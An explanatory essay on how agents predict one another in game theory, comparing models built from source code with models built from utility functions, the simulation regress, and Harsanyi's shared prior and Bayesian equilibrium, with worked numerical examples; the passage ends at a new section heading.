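# Modelling Other Agents by Their Utility Functions Instead of Their Source Code

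## What goes wrong when two agents simulate each other?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as a firm's choice of price or a trading program's choice of bid. Each player has to predict the others. Game theorists have mostly done this with a *utility model*, which represents another agent by what it wants. They write down what each player prefers, assume that each chooses well, and work out what follows. When the players are computer programs, one could predict another more directly by reading its source code and running it. This is a *code model*, which represents the other agent by the program it runs.

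In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on its beliefs and preferences. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Outcomes are usually uncertain, so the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get an expected utility. For example, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an outcome worth 3 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth 1 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. A rational agent, in the narrow sense economists use, takes the option with the highest expected utility. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, then updates them as evidence comes in.

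That description also applies to an agent acting alone, who might be uncertain about the weather. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes decision theory, which treats outcomes as moves of nature, from game theory, in which a player has to work out how the other players will reason. A best response is the choice that gives an agent the highest expected utility, given its prediction of what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest.

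### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's utility first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is therefore worth exactly 1 more whatever *p* is, so it is the best response to every prediction. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

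In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has no reason to predict the other player's choice unless that choice can depend on how the first player decides. Against an opponent who will match whatever they foresee, cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1, so it is useful to know whether the opponent is of that kind. Reading the opponent's source code looks like a good way to find out. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues concede that such access would be unusual even between artificial agents, but they study it as a limiting case because agents who meet normally know at least something about each other.

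### Two programs that run each other

Two programs, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma. Each receives the other's source code and also has its own, which is possible because a program can contain a full description of itself. A runs B, with A's code as B's input, and waits for the answer. If the answer is "cooperate", A cooperates, and otherwise it defects. B does the same with the roles reversed.

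Against a simple opponent this works well. If A meets a program that always defects, A runs it, gets "defect" back at once, and defects. When A meets B, the calls go like this:

1. A starts. Its first instruction is to run B on A's code, so A pauses and a simulated B starts inside it.
2. The simulated B carries out its own first instruction, which is to run A on B's code. It pauses, and a second A starts inside it.
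3. The second A has the same text and the same input as the first, so it does the same thing. It pauses and starts a second B.

The second B will start a third A, and so on. After step 3, the computation is where it was after step 1, except that two more programs are waiting. No copy ever reaches its second instruction. The real B is stuck in the same way. An ordinary computer would run out of memory, and one with unlimited memory would run forever. This is the simulation regress. Any cycle of simulations causes it, so three programs in a ring (A runs B, B runs C, C runs A) would fail too.

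The final lines of the two programs don't affect this. Rewriting B to defect whenever A cooperates would leave the trace unchanged, because B never reaches that line. The original rules are also compatible with each other. Both programs would follow their rules if they both cooperated or both defected, but neither program can reach either outcome by running the other.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) grant that simulation is the natural thing to try, but set it aside because two agents that simulate each other can loop forever. They also discuss an earlier proposal to look directly for pairs of choices that fit both agents' rules. They object that many interesting cases have several such pairs, or none, which leaves the agent without a procedure for choosing. An agent can still use the other program's code without looping, for example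 by searching for a proof about what that program does.

### Programs that do the opposite

The cases with no consistent pair are a different kind of failure, though the two are easily confused. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors between players who are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance. In the extreme version, both predict perfectly and neither randomises. If the first player is going to play rock, the second foresees this and plays paper. But the first foresees paper and so plays scissors, which contradicts the assumption that it plays rock. Starting from paper or scissors leads to a similar contradiction.

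The contradiction would remain even if both players were given their predictions without any computation, so it doesn't depend on an infinite loop. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") and to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong.

The contrary player needs to know the prediction in order to defy it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, the predictor either is inaccurate or doesn't reveal its prediction. A predictor that stays silent can be right about a contrary agent. Silence doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because each player is supposed to predict the other's prediction as well.

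Randomising helps. If the first player in rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability one third, the correct prediction is "one third each", and the second player gains nothing by acting on it, because every reply has the same expected utility. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium. But each player can then predict only the probability of each move, not the move itself. A utility model has the same limitation, because knowing that a player wants to win does not reveal which move comes next.

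Wärneryd uses the contrary rule to argue that no game exists in which players observe each other's complete strategies. In such a game, a strategy would have to specify an action against every possible strategy. With two strategies and two actions, there are four ways to respond, which makes four strategies. There are then sixteen ways to respond to those four, and so on. Any proposed collection of strategies is incomplete because it leaves out the rule "do the opposite of what each strategy does against itself". Wärneryd adds that theorists who want such a game avoid the problem by allowing only strategies that can be written as computer programs.

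That restriction brings the regress back. The contrary rule can be written as a program that takes a program's code, runs that program on its own code, and returns the opposite answer. Given its own code, it would have to return the opposite of whatever it returns, which is impossible. On a real machine, it starts a copy of itself, the copy starts another, and no answer is ever returned. The contradiction for idealised players becomes a failure to finish for programs.

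### The halting problem

The regress is related to the halting problem, but it would occur even if the halting problem did not exist.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. His proof also constructs a program that does the opposite of what is predicted. If a perfect tester existed, we could build a program that takes some code and uses the tester to check whether that code halts when run on itself. Our program would then loop forever if the tester outputs "halts" and stop if it outputs "never halts". When run on its own code, it would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so a perfect tester can't exist.

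By Turing's theorem, no test can correctly decide for every program whether it finishes. Particular programs are often easy to decide, and the three-step trace already proves that A and B never finish. But A cannot protect itself with a general test that checks, before it simulates any opponent, whether the simulation will return.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether an ordinary program halts, doesn't solve the problem. A player with the oracle can predict ordinary programs, but its opponent has the oracle too, and a halting oracle for ordinary programs cannot in general predict a machine that consults one.

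### Binmore, Yudkowsky, and Demski and Garrabrant

The economist Ken Binmore came to the problem by asking what perfect rationality could mean. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he treated players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, and supposed that before play they exchange Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that each encode a complete program. He wanted players to look inside each other because he thought rational play should include the ability to exploit mistakes. A player who assumes that everybody reasons as it does is like a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that the opponents played incorrectly.

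A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can predict an opponent perfectly if it has the opponent's full design. But according to a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, it cannot do so and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Cubitt and Sugden (2014) report in *Common reasoning in games* that Binmore concluded from the regress that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal".

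The loop alone is weak support for that conclusion. The trace of A and B shows only that one method of prediction fails against opponents who use the same method. In some games a player doesn't need to predict at all. For example, a machine that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the best response to either action. The contrary program supports Binmore better, since it defeats any deterministic predictor whose prediction it can work out. His bridge expert also illustrates a weakness of utility models. They assume that the other player chooses rationally, so they are poorly suited to exploiting irrational play.

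In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on decision theory and AI safety, listed problems that his own timeless decision theory could not solve, including one related to the regress. An agent that follows this theory treats its choice as determining what its decision procedure does wherever that procedure runs, including inside someone else's prediction of it. The theory gives answers when the other party's action depends only on the agent's own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the standard case, a predictor has put a large sum in one box only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box and leave a second one.

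The problem is harder when two such agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each predicts the other accurately, and each wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, because it could defect against an unconditional cooperator and get 3. Each agent's decision therefore depends on how the other's decision depends on its own, which leads to an infinite regress. Yudkowsky saw a solution for agents that are alike. Each can expect the other to reach the mirror-image conclusion, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation, which gives each agent 2, and joint defection, which gives each 1. Both agents therefore choose to cooperate. He had no general answer for many agents in different positions.

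In Yudkowsky's version, the regress comes from what each agent's policy refers to. No program runs another, so a better simulator would not remove the regress. In this respect it resembles the regress of expectations, in which one player forms expectations about what the other expects, and so on. Utility models have to deal with that regress too.

Demski and Garrabrant treat this difficulty as part of the larger problem of how agents reason about a world that includes them. To model that world in every detail, an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and it has no room for a model as large as itself. Two agents have the same problem if each tries to hold a complete working copy of the other, including the other's copy of it.

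Demski and Garrabrant accept that Nash equilibrium deals with rock-paper-scissors, but they expect the problem to return through the prior. Bayesian reasoners usually assume that their prior gives the truth at least some probability. In most settings that assumption is at worst unrealistic, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that it may be inconsistent in a game, where the truth includes other agents who are reasoning about this one. Anyone who hopes to avoid the simulation regress by using a prior over other agents needs to address this possible inconsistency.

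Under the proposal, each agent predicts the other's choice from what the other wants. It draws the other's possible utility functions from a shared prior, assumes that the other chooses rationally, and works out the likely choice without running the other's program.

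## What is in a model of an agent by its utility function?

To predict what an agent will do from its utility function, a model also needs the agent's beliefs, the options open to it, and a decision rule that uses all of these to pick an option, usually the one with the highest expected utility.

The tiger game, a standard example in AI planning, shows how the parts combine. A player faces two closed doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, and behind the other a tiger, which costs the player 100. The player can open either door, or pay 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose we want to predict a player who looks no further than the next payoff. We list its three options, work out from what it has heard how likely it thinks each tiger position is, calculate the expected utility of each option, and predict the highest. Opening the left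 door is never best in these cases, so the table leaves it out:

| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Open right | Listen | Predicted choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | −45 | −1 | Listen |
| One from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 | Listen |
| Two from the left | 0.97 | 6.7 | −1 | Open right |

In the second row, for example, opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The utility function is the same in every row, so someone who knew the payoffs but not what the player had heard couldn't make the prediction.

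*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses this game and puts everything the calculation needs into the agent's type: the agent's beliefs, its possible actions and observations, how actions change the world, how observations depend on the world, its rewards, and how it weighs rewards over time. The last item matters here because a player who planned further ahead would also count the value of a growl for later choices.

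The decision rule must also cover ties and mistakes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi split the probability equally among the best actions and give every other action zero. This is brittle because any mistake by the player would have probability zero. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common softer rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a larger β means the agent chooses more reliably. If we apply this rule to the player who has heard one growl, with cost as the negative of utility, the chance of listening is 94 per cent at β = 0.5 and 63 per cent at β = 0.1.

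### Many programs, one utility model

The table doesn't depend on how the player works inside. One program might calculate the probabilities and expected utilities exactly as above. Another might count the growls from each side and open the opposite door once one side leads by two. The second program contains no probabilities or payoffs, yet it makes the same choice as the first after every sequence of growls. A neural network trained to copy either program would work differently inside from both, but the same utility model would describe all three.

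A model of an agent by its utility function can be very short. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the go-playing program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of its move-choosing network would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. They also built a small grid world in which a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. If the triangle only reacts to its last move and to what is in front of it, there are 24 situations with four possible moves in each. That gives 4²⁴ possible rules, so specifying one takes 48 bits. If the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, there are four possible goals, so specifying one takes two bits.

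Modelling an agent by its utility function can shorten the description, but predicting its moves can take more computation. Orseau and colleagues had to solve a planning problem for each balloon before they could predict its moves from a goal, whereas a reactive rule gives the next move by lookup. A short goal can also leave behaviour unexplained. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, for example, doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

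The utility model is short because it leaves things out. If a programmer added a line to the counting program that made it open the left door every 1 April, anyone reading the code would see the line, but the utility model would still predict the right door. In a less contrived case, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that behaviour can depend on processor speed and memory, which they leave out of the type. They suggest that a "complete" type could include such details, which would make the model more accurate but also more complex. Adding enough of them would produce something close to a code model.

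### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes the choice between these kinds of model using the example of predicting a chess computer's moves while playing against it. Taking the *physical stance* means tracing the electrical events through the machine. Taking the *design stance* means following its program step by step, assuming nothing breaks. Taking the *intentional stance* means assigning the machine goals and information and asking which move would be most rational given them. Modelling an agent by its code means taking the design stance, and modelling it by its utility function means taking the intentional stance.

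Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to assume that the machine would find the best move. This prediction can fail in one more way than a design-stance prediction, because it assumes that the design is good as well as that the machine works as designed. He also listed cases where the method gives no clear answer: the predictor may not know the machine's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or the predictor may be worse at chess than the machine. I think the last case usually gets too little attention. A weak player can know a strong program's goal exactly and still have no idea what move it will make, because predicting the move requires solving the same problem that the program solves.

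The method often narrows down what an agent might do without predicting exactly what it will do. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett observes that a typical chess position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Similarly, we usually can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but we may be confident that the trader won't buy utility stocks today.

Dennett argues that ignoring a system's internal workings can be an advantage. In his example, Martians who are perfect physicists predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern if they don't notice that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett accordingly counts any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts as an intentional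 system, "whatever its innards".

This freedom is easy to abuse. Dennett's own example is a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves more generally that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and that there are usually several interpretations. The tiger game is similarly ambiguous, because the counting program would behave identically for any tiger penalty from about 64 to about 354. So a utility function that fits past behaviour may still be wrong, and the error will show when the situation changes.

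### Intentional and subintentional models in AI

AI researchers use "model" more broadly than this. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi applied Dennett's distinction within this wider class. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard description of an agent that plans while uncertain about the state of the world. An ordinary POMDP represents other agents only as noise. For instance, if another player might open a door in the tiger game, the planner treats the doors as sometimes opening by themselves and can't learn anything about whoever is opening them. In their *interactive* POMDP, the planner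 also has beliefs about which model describes the other agent, and revises them as it gets evidence.

Some of these models, called *intentional*, assign beliefs and preferences to the other agent and assume that it chooses rationally. The rest are *subintentional* and predict actions without those assumptions. The simplest subintentional model gives every action the same probability. Another assumes that the agent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which the observer estimates from past play. A more powerful example is a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves between a few internal states. A code model would be subintentional, because one can run a program without assigning it preferences.

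The two classes also differ in what they can describe. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models, so many types correspond to no program. An intentional model can therefore describe an ideally rational agent that nobody could build.

Later systems still model other minds, but often without the exact calculation. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes PsychSim, a simulation tool in which agents hold recursive models of each other, and I-POMDP-Net, which combines beliefs about others with approximate planning in one neural network. ToMCAT itself learns from a large dataset how teams behave and doesn't solve the interactive POMDP.

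### Borrowing one's own decision procedure

A utility model still needs a way to get from a goal to an action, and an agent already has one for choosing its own actions. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that reuse it. Each agent has a neural network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal, and returns a probability for each action. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from the other's position and adjusts the estimated goal until the network gives the observed move a high probability. The estimate is then roughly a goal that would have led the agent itself to make that move.

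In one of the three games, two partners collect coins on a grid. Each has a secret colour, and both gain from coins of either partner's colour and lose from coins of a third colour. Rival agents that learned to predict the partner's next action were right about half the time, but picked up the harmful colour as often as the partner's. The goal-inferring agents picked up clearly more of the partner's colour than the harmful one. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the goal-inferring agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of matches against the rivals, but lost heavily to an agent that was told the other's goal. Across the three games, they settled on the correct goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

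These conditions were favourable because the goals came from a short known list and the players had learned in the same games. In the third game, one player had to hold a door open while the other walked through, and the method could work only once each agent had learned both roles. Its lead over the other methods was smaller in this game. Raileanu and colleagues suggested relaxing the assumption that the other player is just like oneself in later work.

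Researchers have since relaxed it in different ways:

- *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) keeps the inferred goals but learns policies for how the other players pursue them, then searches for a best response.
- Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that many settings have no known list of goals. Their agent learns which information about an opponent is worth representing in a given game. The next move is what matters in rock-paper-scissors, for example, while chess also calls for predicting later positions.
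- Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, stay closest to the original. Their agent learns to infer goals and beliefs from its own behaviour and then applies that skill to others. Because several explanations can fit the same behaviour, training also checks whether the inferred goal and beliefs would reproduce the action. The check uses the agent's own policy, so it can't rule out an explanation that is right for this agent and wrong for a different one.

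The 2018 method also avoids the simulation regress. When an agent runs its network in the other player's place, it fills the slot for "the other's goal" with its own true goal. Unlike the real player, the imagined player therefore already knows what the agent wants and has nothing to infer, so one run of the network is enough.

### Hazelflax

A formal proposal called Hazelflax makes the opposite choice and represents other agents by their code. It is a definition of what it means to maximise expected utility, written as a short program. An agent in it is a pair: what the agent has observed, and the code it runs. A universe is a function that takes the current state and the last choice and returns the next state together with the next agent to choose, or else ends. The definition then works as follows:

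1. Take a candidate policy, which is a rule giving a choice for every possible set of observations.
2. Unfold each possible universe from its start. Whenever the next agent's code is identical to one's own, insert the policy's choice. Otherwise, run that agent's code on its observations.
3. Apply the utility function to the complete history that results, multiply by the prior probability of that universe, and add up over all universes.
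4. Adopt the policy with the highest total, and look up what it recommends for one's actual observations.

The value of a policy π is Σ P(*u*) × U(history of *u* under π), where the sum is over universes *u*. The agent never updates the prior, because it uses evidence only as an input to the policy. It also doesn't need to know which of several identical copies it is, because all of them make the same choice.

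Hazelflax is the first player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and its utility function counts only the first player's payoff. The second player is an exact copy of Hazelflax with prior probability *q*, and otherwise a program that always defects. A policy of cooperating has an expected utility of 2*q*, because the copy also cooperates and the defector leaves the first player with 0. A policy of defecting yields 1 in either case. Hazelflax therefore cooperates if *q* is more than one half.

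The test for identical code prevents an infinite regress here, but only if the codes match exactly. If the second player were the same program with one extra comment, Hazelflax would run it and the regress would begin. The definition requires all agents' code to terminate, so a real program could only approximate the ideal. In a game with a limited number of turns, the approximation can be exact because the last player to move has nobody left to simulate.

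The author considers representing other agents by their utility functions instead of their source code, but decides against it for three reasons. Predicting outcomes may require a model of bounded rationality, meaning the limits and errors of real reasoners. A world in which all agents model each other perfectly may not be logically consistent, and might involve an infinite regress. Although some games have a single equilibrium, game theory doesn't always determine which strategy is best.

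The first reason is a real advantage of code, because running an agent's program reproduces its mistakes. This matters more the further real people and AI systems depart from rational choice. The worry about consistency applies at least as much to code, as the near-copy shows. For utility models, the question is whether there is a consistent set of expectations that the agents can have about each other. The complaint about game theory raises the question of how often utility functions and rationality leave more than one possible answer.

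### The other agent's expectations

Suppose we change Hazelflax so that it represents every other agent by observations and a utility function. Instead of running another agent's code, it then has to work out that agent's best choice. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is best whatever the other agent expects, but it is harder in most games.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag is worth 3 to each of them, but they catch it only if both hunt it. A hare is worth 2, and either can catch one alone. If the second hunter thinks the first will hunt stag with probability *p*, its expected utility is 3*p* from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag when *p* is above two thirds. The first hunter may know this utility function exactly and be certain that the second is rational, and still not know *p*. If the second hunter reasons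 in the same way, a regress of expectations replaces the simulation regress, because *p* depends on what the second hunter thinks the first expects it to do, which depends on what it thinks the first thinks it expects, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi face this regress once an intentional model includes the other agent's beliefs about the first agent. They make it finite by stopping at a chosen depth, where the innermost agent treats everyone else as noise. The hunters' choice then depends on what that noise is assumed to be. If the innermost hunter assumes a 50 per cent chance that the other hunts stag, it hunts hare, and so does every hunter who reasons about it, at any depth. If it assumes 80 per cent, they all hunt stag.

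## How does a shared prior end the regress?

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the hunters' regress at a chosen depth, so their prediction depended on what they assumed at the bottom. An older method, from Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), doesn't require a choice of depth. It replaces the whole series of expectations with one probability distribution that all the players know.

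### Expectations about expectations

Game theorists of the time mostly studied games of *complete information*, in which every player knows the rules, including the other players' utility functions. Harsanyi considered this a serious deficiency, because people in economic, political and military conflicts often lack that knowledge. He thought theorists had made little progress on such cases because analysing them seemed to lead to an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations".

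Suppose two players each know their own utility function but not the other's. Player 1's choice then depends on a series of expectations:

- Its *first-order expectation* is a probability distribution over the utility functions player 2 might have.
- Its *second-order expectation* is a probability distribution over player 2's possible first-order expectations. It describes what player 1 thinks player 2 believes about player 1's utility function.
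- Its *third-order expectation* is a probability distribution over player 2's possible second-order expectations. It describes what player 1 thinks player 2 thinks player 1 believes about player 2's utility function.

The series never ends, and it grows quickly with the number of players. In a game with *n* players, each has *n* − 1 first-order expectations, one about each of the others. Each also has (*n* − 1)² second-order expectations, because each of the others has *n* − 1 first-order expectations of its own. With five players, each has 4 first-order and 16 second-order expectations. Robert Aumann had shown how to define these distributions over distributions rigorously, but Harsanyi judged that any model built from them would still be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

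Players can also be unsure which options the others have, or what those options will lead to. Harsanyi pointed out that both kinds of ignorance can be rewritten as ignorance about utility functions. For example, a general may not know whether the enemy has artillery. The general can treat "fire the artillery" as an option for every possible enemy, but give it an extremely low utility for an enemy without artillery. That enemy will never choose it, which has the same effect as not having the option.

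### The opening lottery

Harsanyi's construction turns the original game into one that begins with a lottery. For two players, it works as follows:

1. List the types that each player might be. A player's type, written *c*₁ or *c*₂, contains everything private that matters to its choice, chiefly its utility function and its beliefs.
2. Give each combination of types a probability, R∗(*c*₁, *c*₂). Harsanyi called R∗ the basic probability distribution. It is the shared prior, and both players know it.
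3. Start the game with a lottery that draws one combination of types from R∗. Each player sees its own type but not the other's.
4. Let each player update on what it has seen. Player 1's probability that the other is of type *c*₂ becomes R∗(*c*₂ | *c*₁), which is R∗(*c*₁, *c*₂) divided by the total probability of all combinations that contain *c*₁.
5. Let both players choose. Their utilities depend on both choices and both types.

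Harsanyi's example is a price war between two firms. Neither firm knows the other's costs and finances, or how much the other knows about its own. The lottery therefore determines each firm's costs and finances and how much each firm learns about its rival.

To see the updating step in numbers, suppose that the firms' costs can only be low or high, and that R∗ is:

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
| --- | --- | --- |
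| **Firm 1 low** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Firm 1 high** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 finds that its costs are low, only the top row remains possible. It concludes that firm 2's costs are low with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If firm 1's costs were high, it would put that probability at 0.2.

The new game has complete but *imperfect* information, meaning the players know the rules but haven't seen every earlier move. Poker players, for example, can't see each other's cards, but they know what is in the deck and how the dealer deals. Game theorists already had methods for such games.

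In most real cases, no lottery assigned the firms their costs. Harsanyi argued that this doesn't matter to a player who reasons with probabilities, because such a player treats a personal probability of 0.8 like a known chance of 0.8. He proposed as a postulate that firms should play the original game and the lottery game in the same way if their actual beliefs equal the ones that R∗ would give them. The argument needs beliefs that a single R∗ could have produced, and economists dispute how often people or programs have such beliefs. In *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) likewise distinguishes players who really lack information about each other from players who didn't see the result of an actual chance move. He considers the difference important for interpretation, although the same mathematics can represent both.

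Harsanyi also described the lottery as chance picking the two firms from a large pool of possible firms with different costs and finances. An outside observer who knew exactly what the firms know in common would see the situation this way.

### Bayesian equilibrium

In the lottery game, a strategy is a function that gives an action for every type the player could be. Even a firm that knows its costs are low needs a plan for high costs, because its rival doesn't know which it has. The rival's best price depends on what both a low-cost and a high-cost firm would charge, so to predict that price, the low-cost firm has to work out what it would have charged if its costs were high.

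A pair of strategies *s*₁ and *s*₂ is a Bayesian equilibrium if no type of either player expects to gain by changing its action. For player 1, this means that for every type *c*₁ and every alternative action *a*:

Σ R∗(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × U₁(*s*₁(*c*₁), *s*₂(*c*₂); *c*₁, *c*₂) ≥ Σ R∗(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × U₁(*a*, *s*₂(*c*₂); *c*₁, *c*₂)

Both sums run over player 2's possible types. The left side is the expected utility of following the strategy, and the right side is the expected utility of switching to *a* while player 2's strategy stays the same. The same condition must hold for player 2.

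Reinhard Selten suggested a model to Harsanyi in which every type is a separate player. If two players have three possible types each, six players choose actions, and then a lottery picks one of each original player's types to receive the payoffs. A Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among those six players. Manea defines it in essentially this way in *Bayesian Games*. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that every Nash equilibrium of the lottery game gives a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

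Some Bayesian equilibria need hardly any reasoning about the other side's expectations. The University of Helsinki's *Game theory lecture 6* (2012) describes a firm that is deciding whether to enter a market. If it enters, it gains 1 if the established firm doesn't expand and loses 1 otherwise. Whatever the newcomer does, the established firm does better to expand if its costs are low and not to expand if they are high. With a one in three chance of high costs, entering is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the newcomer stays out. It doesn't need to consider what the established firm expects, because that firm's best choice depends only on its own costs.

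### Two agents and one project

The University of Helsinki lecture also contains a game in which each side's choice does depend on what it expects from the other. Two agents who can't communicate each decide whether to pay for a project. If at least one pays, the project goes ahead and is worth 1 to each. An agent who pays bears its own private cost *c*, even if the other pays too. The costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and both agents know this.

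An agent's type here is just its cost. Because the costs are independent, an agent's own cost tells it nothing about the other's.

Let *z* be the chance that the other agent pays. An agent who pays gets 1 − *c*. An agent who doesn't pay gets 1 if the other pays and 0 otherwise, so it gets *z* on average. Paying is therefore at least as good as not paying when *c* ≤ 1 − *z*. Whatever an agent expects of the other, its best response is to pay if its cost is at or below the threshold 1 − *z*.

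If the other agent's threshold is *t*, it pays with probability *t*/2, because its cost is uniform on a range of length 2. The best response is then a threshold of 1 − *t*/2. When both agents use the same threshold, it has to satisfy

*t* = 1 − *t*/2,

which gives *t* = 2/3. Each agent pays with probability one third. Allowing the agents to have different thresholds doesn't add any solutions, since *t*₁ = 1 − *t*₂/2 and *t*₂ = 1 − *t*₁/2 hold together only when both equal 2/3.

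For example, an agent with a cost of 0.6 gets 0.4 by paying and expects 0.33 by not paying, so it pays. An agent with a cost of 0.7 would get only 0.3 by paying, so it doesn't. If both agents have a cost of 0.7, the project fails, even though a single payment of 0.7 would have produced a total benefit of 2. The project goes ahead with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and with probability 1/9 both agents pay although one payment would have been enough.

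Each agent has now predicted the other's rule exactly, without seeing or running its code. It still can't predict the other's action exactly, because that depends on a cost that only the other knows.

### What happens to the nested reasoning

The agents could also have reached the threshold by thinking about each other's thoughts. Suppose an agent begins by assuming that the other never pays. It should then pay whenever its cost is at most 1. But the other agent can reason in the same way, so the first agent should respond to a threshold of 1 instead, and so on:

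| Threshold the agent expects the other to use | Chance that the other pays | Best threshold in response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (never pays) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 11/16 |

The thresholds 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 alternate above and below 2/3, and each is half as far from it as the one before. Ten rounds after the initial threshold of 1, the agent's threshold would be within 0.0004 of 2/3.

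The initial guess doesn't affect the limit, and the agents don't even need one. No rational agent pays a cost above 1, so the other agent pays at most half the time. Anyone with a cost below 1/2 should therefore pay. That means the other pays at least a quarter of the time, so nobody with a cost above 3/4 should pay. Repeating this reasoning brings the upper and lower bounds on the threshold closer and closer to 2/3. It requires only the shared prior and the assumption that each agent is rational, knows that the other is, and so on. The hunters' choice, by contrast, depended on the initial assumption.

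The threshold 2/3 is a *fixed point* of the best-response rule, meaning that if I expect you to use 2/3, my best response is also 2/3. If I expect you to expect 2/3 from me, I again expect 2/3 from you, and the same holds at every further level. The regress of expectations still exists, but all its levels now contain the same number, which an agent can find by solving one equation instead of going through the levels. The programs A and B also had consistent outcomes available, but they could only go through the levels.

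Solving the equation and working through the levels of reasoning don't always give the same result. If the costs were uniform on 0 to 1 instead, the best response to a threshold of *t* would be 1 − *t*. Nested reasoning would give thresholds of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, even though *t* = 1/2 is a fixed point. This version also has other equilibria, such as one where one agent always pays and the other never does, and the agents can't tell from the equation alone which to expect.

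The shared prior therefore settles only what the agents believe about each other's utility functions. Harsanyi's regress was about those functions, and the prior ends it completely here, because each agent believes that the other's cost is uniform on 0 to 2, believes that the other believes the same about its own cost, and so on. The equilibrium condition is still needed to determine what the other agent will do. In the stag hunt, the hunters already know each other's utility functions, so a prior over those functions would give them no new information. Harsanyi acknowledged this limit when he called the construction of the lottery game "only a partial answer", because someone still has to define what counts as a solution to it.

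### How one type contains a whole hierarchy of beliefs

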